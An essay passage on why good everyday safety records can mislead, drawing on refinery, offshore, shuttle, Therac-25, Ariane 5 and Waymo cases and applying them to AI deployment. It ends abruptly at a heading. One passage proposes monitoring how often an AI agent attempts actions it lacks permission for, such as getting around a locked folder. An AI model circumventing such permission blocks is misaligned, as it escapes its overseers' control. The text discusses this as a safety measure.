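
SpaceX did avoid one earlier mistake. The first Delta 3 rocket went out of control in 1998 after using up the hydraulic fluid that steered its booster engines. Convair had solved a similar problem on the Atlas in the 1970s by letting fuel replace any hydraulic fluid that leaked, but the Delta 3's designers hadn't adopted the idea. On Falcon 1, SpaceX used the rocket's fuel instead of separate hydraulic fluid. The Space Review supposes that SpaceX's engineers had the Delta 3 in mind. That failure was only a few years old when they designed Falcon 1, and many of the people who had seen it were still building rockets.

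## Disasters that followed good everyday safety records

Some of the worst industrial accidents happened at sites where few workers had been getting hurt and managers took the low injury rate as a sign that the whole operation was safe. An AI developer could reason the same way from a falling number of user complaints. This reasoning is sound if small harms and disasters have the same causes, but at an oil refinery they mostly have different ones.

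### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, contract workers at BP's refinery in Texas City returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating an excellent injury record, according to *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Shortly afterwards, an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The board's earlier *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) explains the causes. Operators restarting a distillation tower pumped in flammable liquid for over three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate alarm failed. Liquid eventually shot out of a vent stack with an outdated, unsafe design, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. Everyone who died was in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 37 metres to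 the vent system.

The injury rate that BP relied on has a simple formula:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked.

The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. The US government's version leaves out deaths. BP included them but counted each death as one injury, so a year with one death and nine cut hands would look slightly better than a year with eleven cut hands. A more basic problem is that most workplace injuries are falls, cuts and strains, and an overfilled tower doesn't raise the rate until it explodes.

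Process safety means preventing explosions and other rare, large accidents, as distinct from protecting workers against everyday injuries. BP also had figures on process safety, and they were getting worse.

| What BP recorded at Texas City | How it changed |
|---|---|
| Injury rate | "Best ever" by July 2004 |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | From 399 a year to 607 between 2002 and 2004 |
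| Process-safety tasks completed | From 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004 |
| Equipment availability | Worsened from 2002 to 2004, when it ranked 79th of 82 US refineries |

The most specific warning was the tower's own history. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the gauge in over three quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for more than an hour. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't look for it in the computer records. The vent system had also released flammable material eight times. Three of those releases were not recorded in any BP database, and BP investigated at most two of the eight as safety incidents.

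Many people at the refinery expected a disaster. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and some workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". A business plan dated 15 March 2005 included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever. Senior BP executives had considered intervening further but held back because injury rates had improved.

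According to the consultants, injuries got this emphasis because an injury counted against whoever was in charge that year, while neglected equipment would probably fail under someone else's management. The reported injury rate may also have been too low, since the business plan listed incidents going unreported out of "fear of consequences" among its main risks. The regulator relied on injury rates too, and concentrated its inspections on workplaces where they were high, which left less attention for refineries like this one.

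An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, came to the same conclusion about BP's American refineries. It accepted that BP had greatly reduced injuries but found that the company "mistakenly interpreted" this as a sign that process safety was acceptable, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* adds that BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five refineries. BP's safety work had reduced the injuries it measured, presumably in part through real skill, but that skill did not include keeping flammable liquid inside a tower.

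### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico with the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned and operated by Transocean. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst up the well and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17. Company executives had flown out that day partly to praise the crew for seven years without a lost-time incident, meaning an injury that keeps someone off work. A U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigator saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City. Transocean later told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, judging by its injury statistics.

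Transocean had a warning four months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout. In December 2009, oil and gas flowed up a well onto one of its rigs in the North Sea, and the crew narrowly avoided disaster, the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reports. Transocean wrote an advisory about the incident but never sent it to the Deepwater Horizon's crew or anyone else outside the North Sea.

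Another warning came on the Deepwater Horizon itself on 8 March 2010, when the crew was slow to respond to signs of a kick, an unwanted flow of oil or gas into the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP's investigation looked only at the geology, with the aim of losing less drilling time. BP discussed the findings informally with Transocean, which doesn't appear to have changed anything. An AI developer could easily make a similar mistake. If an agent wrecks a test environment, a reliability team may work out how the agent can complete the task next time without asking why it had permission to do the damage.

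In response to the board's criticism, Transocean said it was gratified that the board had recognized its commitment to personal safety. The board had argued that the company could learn little about the risk of a blowout from its personal safety record.

### O-rings and foam

The injury rates at Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon had little to do with the accidents that followed. The space shuttle is a more troubling case, because NASA's engineers were recording damage that was directly relevant to its accidents, and managers still found it reassuring.

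The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. NASA managers knew as early as 1977 that the rings sealed poorly in the cold, according to Motherboard's *How mistakes were made*, and engineers found damaged seals after several flights. The design didn't allow for any damage, but each shuttle came back, and managers gradually began treating the damage as normal. When hot gas had burned a third of the way through one ring, officials described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected that a ring that was never meant to burn had no safety factor once it started burning.

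Ring damage on earlier shuttle flights was evidence of the risk of launching in the cold. On the evening before Challenger's last flight, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against a cold launch, but they were looking mainly at flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission that investigated the accident also considered the undamaged flights. All four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or below had damage, but only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above did. Challenger launched on 28 January 1986 in air at 36°F (2°C), about 15°F colder than any previous launch. A joint failed, and all seven crew members died. The earlier flights had been a fair test of launching in mild weather, but not in the cold Challenger faced.

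The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. People can accept a small departure from the design, see nothing terrible happen, and then use that departure as the standard for judging the next one, all without being reckless at any step.

NASA repeated this pattern with the insulating foam on the shuttle's fuel tank. The original requirements allowed no debris to hit the shuttle, but investigators later found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable photographs. Managers came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem, since technicians could repair the damage between flights. In January 2003, a large piece of foam hit the leading edge of Columbia's left wing. Engineers asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't pursue them. On re-entry, hot gas entered the wing through the resulting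 hole and the shuttle broke up, killing the crew. The earlier strikes had shown only that the shuttle could survive foam of the sizes that had hit it before, in the places where it had been hit.

### How people judge near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people in general read near misses this way. They first asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager in a story about a space mission. Depending on the version, the manager's decisions led to success, failure, or a near miss in which only luck saved the mission. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating of the manager whose mission failed.

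In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data on failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses, and that group took more risks. Dillon and Tinsley found that participants hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, and seem to have felt safer at the same odds. A lower estimate could have made the extra risk sensible, since surviving a danger is some evidence that the danger is small.

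In a later study of floods and hurricanes by the same researchers and Matthew Cronin, professional risk experts as well as the public took fewer precautions after a near miss, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

Another set of experiments found a weak effect in the opposite direction. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combines seven experiments in which 841 students repeatedly chose a house in one of three simulated villages. One village was safe. In each of the other two, a house had a 0.9% chance of damage per round, in one village from rare disasters that hit nearly every house and in the other from more common disasters that hit a few. Participants became slightly more likely to move to reduce their risk after a disaster hit their neighbours but missed them, and much more likely to after one hit their own house.

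The difference may come from how obvious the luck was. Participants in the villages could see the exact odds throughout, and a black square next to their own house was hard to mistake for evidence of good management. Risk consultant Peter Sandman's *Interpreting near misses* (2014) describes research by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin that supports this. People took far fewer precautions after a near miss that seemed to show how well the safeguards had worked. If the near miss instead showed how vulnerable they were, they took only about as many precautions as people who had heard of no near miss.

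These are mostly studies of individuals with little at stake, and an organization can have rules that correct for its members' instincts. But *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found a similar weakness in airlines, which have more such rules than almost any other organization. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but they made changes after near misses only when there were obvious signs of major risk. Near misses that looked harmless may have received too little attention, and most near misses in low-stakes AI use look harmless.

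### Heinrich's triangle

People studied Texas City and the other cases because they ended in disaster, which limits their value as evidence. Sandman points out that investigators nearly always find earlier warnings, but rarely check whether similar plants that never exploded had just as many. The cases prove that a site can have a good everyday record shortly before a disaster, but we can't tell from them whether sites with fewer small accidents have fewer large ones on average.

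Many safety managers believe that preventing minor accidents also prevents major ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and in 1931 published a ratio that managers still draw as a triangle. He proposed that for each accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. He reasoned that the same unsafe act usually does no harm but occasionally causes a serious injury, so preventing the 300 harmless accidents should also prevent the major one.

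Later researchers couldn't find the records behind Heinrich's figures, and other studies have produced different ratios. In 1993, Britain's Health and Safety Executive found 7 minor injuries and 189 accidents without injury for each injury that kept someone off work for more than three days. Some of the difference must come from how each study defined its categories. A triangle proves very little by itself, because any workplace with more small accidents than large ones will produce one, even if the two are unrelated.

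Better evidence compares workplaces or types of accident. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found in 2018 that those with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. This supports Heinrich, although a typical mining death resembles a typical mining injury more than an explosion resembles a cut hand. Linda Bellamy's 2015 analysis of about 23,000 Dutch workplace accidents found that the ratio of deaths to lesser injuries varied considerably by hazard. Bellamy concluded that small accidents can reveal the causes of large ones, as long as both involve the same hazard. Heinrich's own ratio was for accidents of the same kind, a condition that a company can easily violate by adding all its injuries together.

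The condition is clearer if we write the expected number of severe accidents as a sum over causes:

expected severe accidents = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …

Here n is the number of small incidents from each cause, and p is the chance that one such incident turns into a severe accident. In this invented example, a plant has 290 slips and cuts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fatal, and 10 tower overfills, each with a 1 in 100 chance of causing an explosion. The plant can expect a severe accident about once every eight years. A safety campaign then halves the slips and cuts, while poor maintenance raises the overfills to 15. Total incidents fall by 47%, but the expected number of severe accidents rises by 28%, to about one every six years.

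The triangle also works only if p, the chance that a near miss turns into an accident, stays roughly constant. Sandman notes that more near misses are plainly a warning if we know p. If we don't, each harmless one is also evidence that the danger is small, which is how most employees interpret near-miss stories. p can also change without anyone noticing. When BP put trailers beside the vent system at Texas City, an overfilled tower became far more likely to kill people. Moving an AI model from writing essays to operating a power grid changes p for many of its faults at once.

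### What a useful measure tracks

A low-stakes measure is informative about severe harm only if it tracks things that would also contribute to a disaster. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), writing for the US Defense Department, likewise consider near misses valuable because they share precursors with real mishaps. At Texas City, one such measure would have been the number of startups in which the liquid rose above the gauge's range. For offshore operations, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggested tracking how often something challenges the protective barriers and what share of safety-critical activities lack an up-to-date procedure. It also wanted companies to monitor how promptly they check safety-critical equipment and how crews respond to trouble in the well, according to Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012).

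Several of these measures have close counterparts in AI. A developer could record how often an agent attempts something it has no permission to do, whether the block holds, and how long staff take to notice. It can collect these figures in deployments where mistakes do little harm. If an agent that files newsletters tries to get around a locked folder, nobody is hurt, but the developer learns something that may matter in a control room. The number of users who complain about clumsy prose is much more like the number of minor injuries, such as cut hands.

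A well-chosen measure can become useless once people are judged by it. Staff at BP's Texas City refinery ticked off steps in the startup procedure that they hadn't carried out. But rewards also had some benefit. The refinery's process safety manager said the share of process-safety tasks completed had fallen since BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. A developer that wants reliable figures would probably have to reward people for reporting trouble as well as for reducing it, and regularly test the safeguards that staff have marked as working.

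## What trouble-free use proves about a harsher setting

A developer often has no accidents to study, only a long record of use in which nothing went badly wrong. Statisticians can calculate how much such a record proves about more use of the same kind, but it proves very little about a different kind of use without further assumptions. Engineers on the Therac-25 radiation machine and the Ariane 5 rocket made such assumptions about software that had worked for years, and the assumptions were wrong.

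### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a system has the same small chance p of failing, and no use affects another. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)^n.

If each use independently has a 3/n chance of failure, the chance of n uses without a failure is about 5%, and at any higher failure rate it is lower. So after n uses without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. A thousand uses without a failure give an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000, and a million give about 3 in a million. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but we can't establish that from the record alone.

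The calculation assumes that someone notices the failures. If a writing assistant puts a wrong dose in a leaflet and nobody complains, that use counts as trouble-free. The calculation also assumes that the uses are independent. A million people who ask for much the same birthday message provide far fewer than a million independent tests. The bound applies only to the mix of uses that produced the record, whether those uses are conversations, radiation treatments or miles driven.

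### How much testing is enough

The rule is demanding even when the setting stays the same. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, a typical target for life-critical software. That is one failure in about 10 billion hours of operation. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

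Such targets aren't excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that if a critical aircraft system fails once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

Removing faults along the way helps less and less, because the frequent ones appear first and the rest take ever longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment on another program and estimated that programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach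 the one-in-a-billion target, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards without trouble. This is awkward for an AI developer that retrains its model every few weeks. Low-stakes use is so instructive because developers can repair faults quickly, but strictly speaking, they have to start counting trouble-free use from zero after each repair.

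In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

Accumulating enough test hours may be less of an obstacle for AI. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow a test with more than ten copies of a system, but an AI company can run a million copies of a model at once, enough to accumulate 10 billion hours in about 14 months. However, those hours would cover only the tasks that users happened to want done.

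### One fault in two settings

Littlewood and Strigini emphasize that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it runs. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. In 1993, nobody could use test results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. Researchers didn't even know how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on software.

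Suppose an AI model occasionally confuses two labels that differ by a single character. To use invented numbers, this might cause one failure in 10 million uses in emails and newsletters, but one in 1,000 in a control room, where hundreds of switches have similar codes.

| | Mundane use | High-stakes use |
|---|---|---|
| How often the fault causes a failure | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Number of uses | 1 million | 1,000 |
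| Chance of at least one failure | about 10% | 63% |
| Uses needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | 30 million | 3,000 |

A million mundane uses will produce no failures about 90% of the time. If so, the developer can correctly conclude that the model fails in fewer than 3 in a million mundane uses. But its failure rate in the control room is more than 300 times that bound.

About 3,000 simulated control-room uses would be as likely to expose the fault as 30 million emails, as long as the simulation included the confusing labels.

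Many faults will be about as common in high-stakes use as in low-stakes use, and some will be more common in low-stakes use. A developer finds and repairs these faults first, so those that remain after a long low-stakes deployment will tend to be ones that low-stakes use seldom triggers. The better the developer has been at repairing the faults it sees, the weaker its clean record may be as evidence about the faults that remain.

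### Giving partial credit for past use

Ignoring the earlier record altogether would be wasteful. Engineers can give it some weight using Bayesian methods, which combine prior beliefs with new evidence, but each method needs an assumption that the record can't supply.

The simplest method is to apply a transfer rate, as in a learning curve. With m clean uses in the new setting, n clean uses in the old one and a transfer rate of a, the upper bound is roughly

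3 / (m + a × n).

If the transfer rate a is 0.1, a million clean mundane uses count as 100,000 high-stakes ones, and the bound is 3 in 100,000. For the fault with the labels, that bound is too low by a factor of more than 30. The right value of a would have been one ten-thousandth, which reduces the million uses to a hundred. Engineers can't tell which value is right from a record with no failures. They could compare the two settings on faults common enough to count, but they would have to assume that rare faults carry over at a similar rate.

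Another method is to divide uses into types of situation, estimate the failure rate for each, and weight the rates by how often each type will occur in the new setting:

failure rate in the new setting = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here w is a type's share of the new uses and p is its failure rate. This works well if each type of situation is equally difficult in both settings and the old record contains many examples of each. It fails for situations that rarely arose before, which may be the reason the new setting is dangerous.

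Engineers can also start from an argument that the old record applies in full, and estimate the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose they are 90% sure that the control room is no harder for the model than the office, and believe that if they are wrong, the model will fail once in 1,000 uses. The 10% chance that they are wrong adds 1 in 10,000 to the expected failure rate, and further office use won't reduce it. But 5,000 uses without a failure in a realistic simulation of the control room would cut that chance to less than 0.1%.

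This is the most favourable result for gradual deployment, since establishing a rate of 3 in a million from scratch would take a million direct uses. But it depends heavily on how often the engineers think the model would fail if they were wrong. If it would fail once in 100,000 uses, 5,000 uses without a failure would leave their doubt at nearly 10%.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six known patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government records.

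The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had adapted software from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Those machines could work without a computer and kept the usual hardware safety features. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks prevented unsafe operation. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

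In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She went back, corrected it and carried on within about eight seconds. The screen showed the correction, but the part of the program setting the magnets did not register it. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000, concentrated on about a square centimetre of his back. The machine displayed an underdose. The patient died five months later. A second patient was overdosed in the same way in April and died in May.

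The hospital had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years before its first serious accident. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only accident rates above about 1 in 170 patients. Conditions had also changed, because the operator had become faster with practice and the fault appeared only when someone edited quickly. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist told them to type faster.

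The Therac-20 had the same bug. At a training centre in Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students arrived, then the problem stopped for months. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist found that the students' unusual ways of editing set off the bug, and that the protective circuits then kept the beam from turning on. The software was failing regularly, but a count of injuries would not have shown it because this bug injured no one.

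So the loss of the interlocks was the change that mattered. With them in place, a lethal fault had looked like an electrical nuisance. A proper safety analysis would have caught the danger, even without finding the bug. In its 1983 analysis, AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justification. If the analysts had asked what would happen when the software did select the wrong mode, they would have seen that too little protected the patient from that error.

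To find the bug, AECL could have investigated every time a Therac-20 interlock stopped the beam, or measured the Therac-25's beam while testers edited as fast as an experienced operator. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant "2,700 hours of use". Even 2,700 trouble-free hours could show only that failures occurred less often than about once every 900 hours.

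Repairing the bug wasn't enough, because a different fault exposed a patient in Yakima, Washington, to an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86 in January 1987. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software then skipped a check on the position of the equipment. The eventual changes included hardware that shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software does. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is "a quality of the system in which the software is used" and that heavy use elsewhere doesn't make reused software safe.

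A person usually reads a writing assistant's draft before sending it and can catch mistakes, so the assistant's good record depends on both the model and the reader. Before letting the model send instructions by itself, a developer would need to know how often readers had been correcting it, which can't be learned from a count of complaints.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The cause was software in the units that measured the rocket's position and movement. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the units were practically the same as those on Ariane 4, where they had worked well.

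One part of the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown stopped at the last moment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A value related to that speed became too large for the software to store as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit followed about a twentieth of a second later. The main computer then treated an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.

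The rule of three does not help in this case. On Ariane 4's path, the value could not become large enough to cause the failure, so a thousand more successful Ariane 4 flights would have added no evidence about this failure. The change of path raised its chance from practically zero to near certainty.

A second unit didn't help either, because both ran identical software and received much the same data. The engineers had planned for random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once. Butler and Finelli doubt that even separately written programs fail independently. An AI developer that uses one copy of a model to check another should expect the same problem.

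The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that a ground test of the real unit with simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight was feasible and would have exposed the fault. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested against it. In the full flight simulations, engineers used software models instead of the real units. They had planned to include the real ones but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified.

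The engineers had identified seven values that might grow too large and cause this type of error, and they protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed that physical limits or large safety margins made an error impossible. The board found no evidence that they had used any flight-path data to check this.

Ariane 5 is encouraging in one way, because the engineers knew the new flight path before the launch and could have tested for exactly what had changed. Doing the same for an AI model that moves from newsletters to a power grid would be harder, because the two settings differ in thousands of ways and the developer would have to guess which of them affect the model's behavior.

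### Small changes and current AI models

Current AI models can fail when a question changes only slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four closely related questions, which most people find easy. In one family, the questions show words in coloured letters and ask for the colours of the second letter of each word, the third letter, the vowels or the second consonant.

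Each model tried each question six times. From these results, Kelly and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy on a single try and the chance that it would answer correctly in 16 out of 16 tries, with four tries at each question in a family.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
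| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 85.8% when they had to get a question right on all 16 tries. Some of this drop is expected, because 16 tries offer more chances to fail than one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly over its tries, it would get all 16 right on only about 70% of questions. It does much better because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong.

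This concentration makes the faults easy to miss. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failures had them on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Models failed that question in 78 of 108 tries, but failed the other three in only 11 of 324. A tester who chose one of those three could have repeated it many times and seen almost no failures.

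The scores don't apply to ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in reading images. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about four points on the stricter measure. Individual volunteers got 91% of the original questions right on one attempt, so people might well do worse than the best models by the 16-try standard.

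Consistency is also improving quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol got all 16 tries right 54% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, did so 87% of the time. But if one mistake can do severe harm, failing in even a small share of slightly altered situations is unacceptable, and a high average score can hide those failures. For a control-room model, testing several versions of each emergency will probably reveal more than repeating one version many times.

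## Self-driving cars from easy roads to hard ones

Self-driving cars are probably the best available test of whether safety experience with AI carries over to harder conditions. Waymo has moved its driverless taxis from quiet suburbs to dense cities and then to freeways, and US regulators make it report its crashes. Its record suggests experience carried over well from one city to the next, but less well from city streets to freeways.

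### From Phoenix to San Francisco

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project, with test drivers ready to take over. In 2018 it received California's first permit to test cars with nobody at the wheel. It limited these cars to a few towns around its headquarters, an area it said it knew well, according to Hawkins's *Waymo fully driverless car permit california dmv* (2018). It opened a taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, and added freeway rides for the public in late 2025. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

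Waymo publishes its crash rates by city, next to an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed in the same areas. These are the rates for crashes in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
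| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower |

Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent than for human drivers.

Human drivers' injury-crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's is only about 20% higher in San Francisco. If Waymo had mostly learned facts about Phoenix, its rate should have risen much more. This is good evidence of transfer, though local experience may also have kept the rate down. Waymo tests its cars in each new city before offering rides, and the figures combine several years, so they include a lot of local experience and could hide a bad first few months.

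*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo with human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. It is an independent study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. It found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. Waymo's crash rate fell between 2023 and 2024 in both Phoenix and San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had just started, its rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes in roughly half a million miles. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so the early Austin record is almost no evidence of how Waymo compared with human drivers there.

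In 2017, Teoh and Kidd found a 64% lower crash rate for Google's earlier test cars. Teoh and colleagues conclude that Waymo has maintained its level of safety as it moved into new conditions, but warn that this may not hold in places it enters later.

### How to count a human driver's crashes

Waymo starts by estimating the crash rate of human drivers from police records and mileage in the counties where its cars drive, excluding freeways. About 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy areas have more crashes per mile.

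Teoh and colleagues read companies' descriptions of crashes involving driverless and test cars, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. This avoided the need to estimate unreported crashes. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined met that standard. Their judgements are subjective and Waymo's adjustment relies on a national estimate, but both methods give large reductions, which is reassuring because their weaknesses differ.

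Injuries fell partly because there were fewer people in the cars. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. This can't be the main explanation, though, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent in Waymo's figures.

Waymo's roads may have been easier too. Nearly half of its crashes in the study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so doing better than average doesn't mean driving as well as a careful person.

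Neither comparison covers freeways. Waymo ran no driverless cars on them during the period Teoh and colleagues studied, and says it still has too few freeway miles to compare. The public statistics therefore leave out the roads where Waymo has recently had the most trouble.

### What Waymo had to learn again

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognized and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, attributes the incidents to the software failing to recognize the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards,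 or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The fault came back in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo made another update on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in every other market and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It still had no final fix in late November, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026).

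The June update didn't remove the fault, and we can't tell whether it reduced the risk, because Waymo's safety figures don't report freeway miles separately. If its cars drove far more on freeways in October than in May, a similar number of incidents could mean a lower rate.

Waymo's cars must have passed many cones on city streets, but this experience did not prepare them for cones on freeways, probably because a confused car on a city street can usually slow down or stop. On a freeway, stopping is dangerous too, so the software has to weigh one hazard against another. A separate recall over floods fits this explanation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) warns that on faster roads a Waymo car might detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. The ability to recognize a hazard may carry over from slower roads to faster ones even when the right response to it doesn't.

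Waymo cars had trouble with school buses on ordinary streets. In autumn 2025, Austin's school district reported that they had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times, including some after Waymo updated its software to prevent this. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December. The cars hit nobody, so these incidents didn't affect Waymo's crash rate. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed another recall on the same day as its latest freeway recall, because its cars didn't always stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

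Waymo's skill at handling incidents seems to have transferred better than its knowledge of how to drive. In both April and May, its safety committee met the day after the latest incidents and restricted freeway driving, but Waymo has found the fault much harder to fix than to notice.

### Cruise and Tesla

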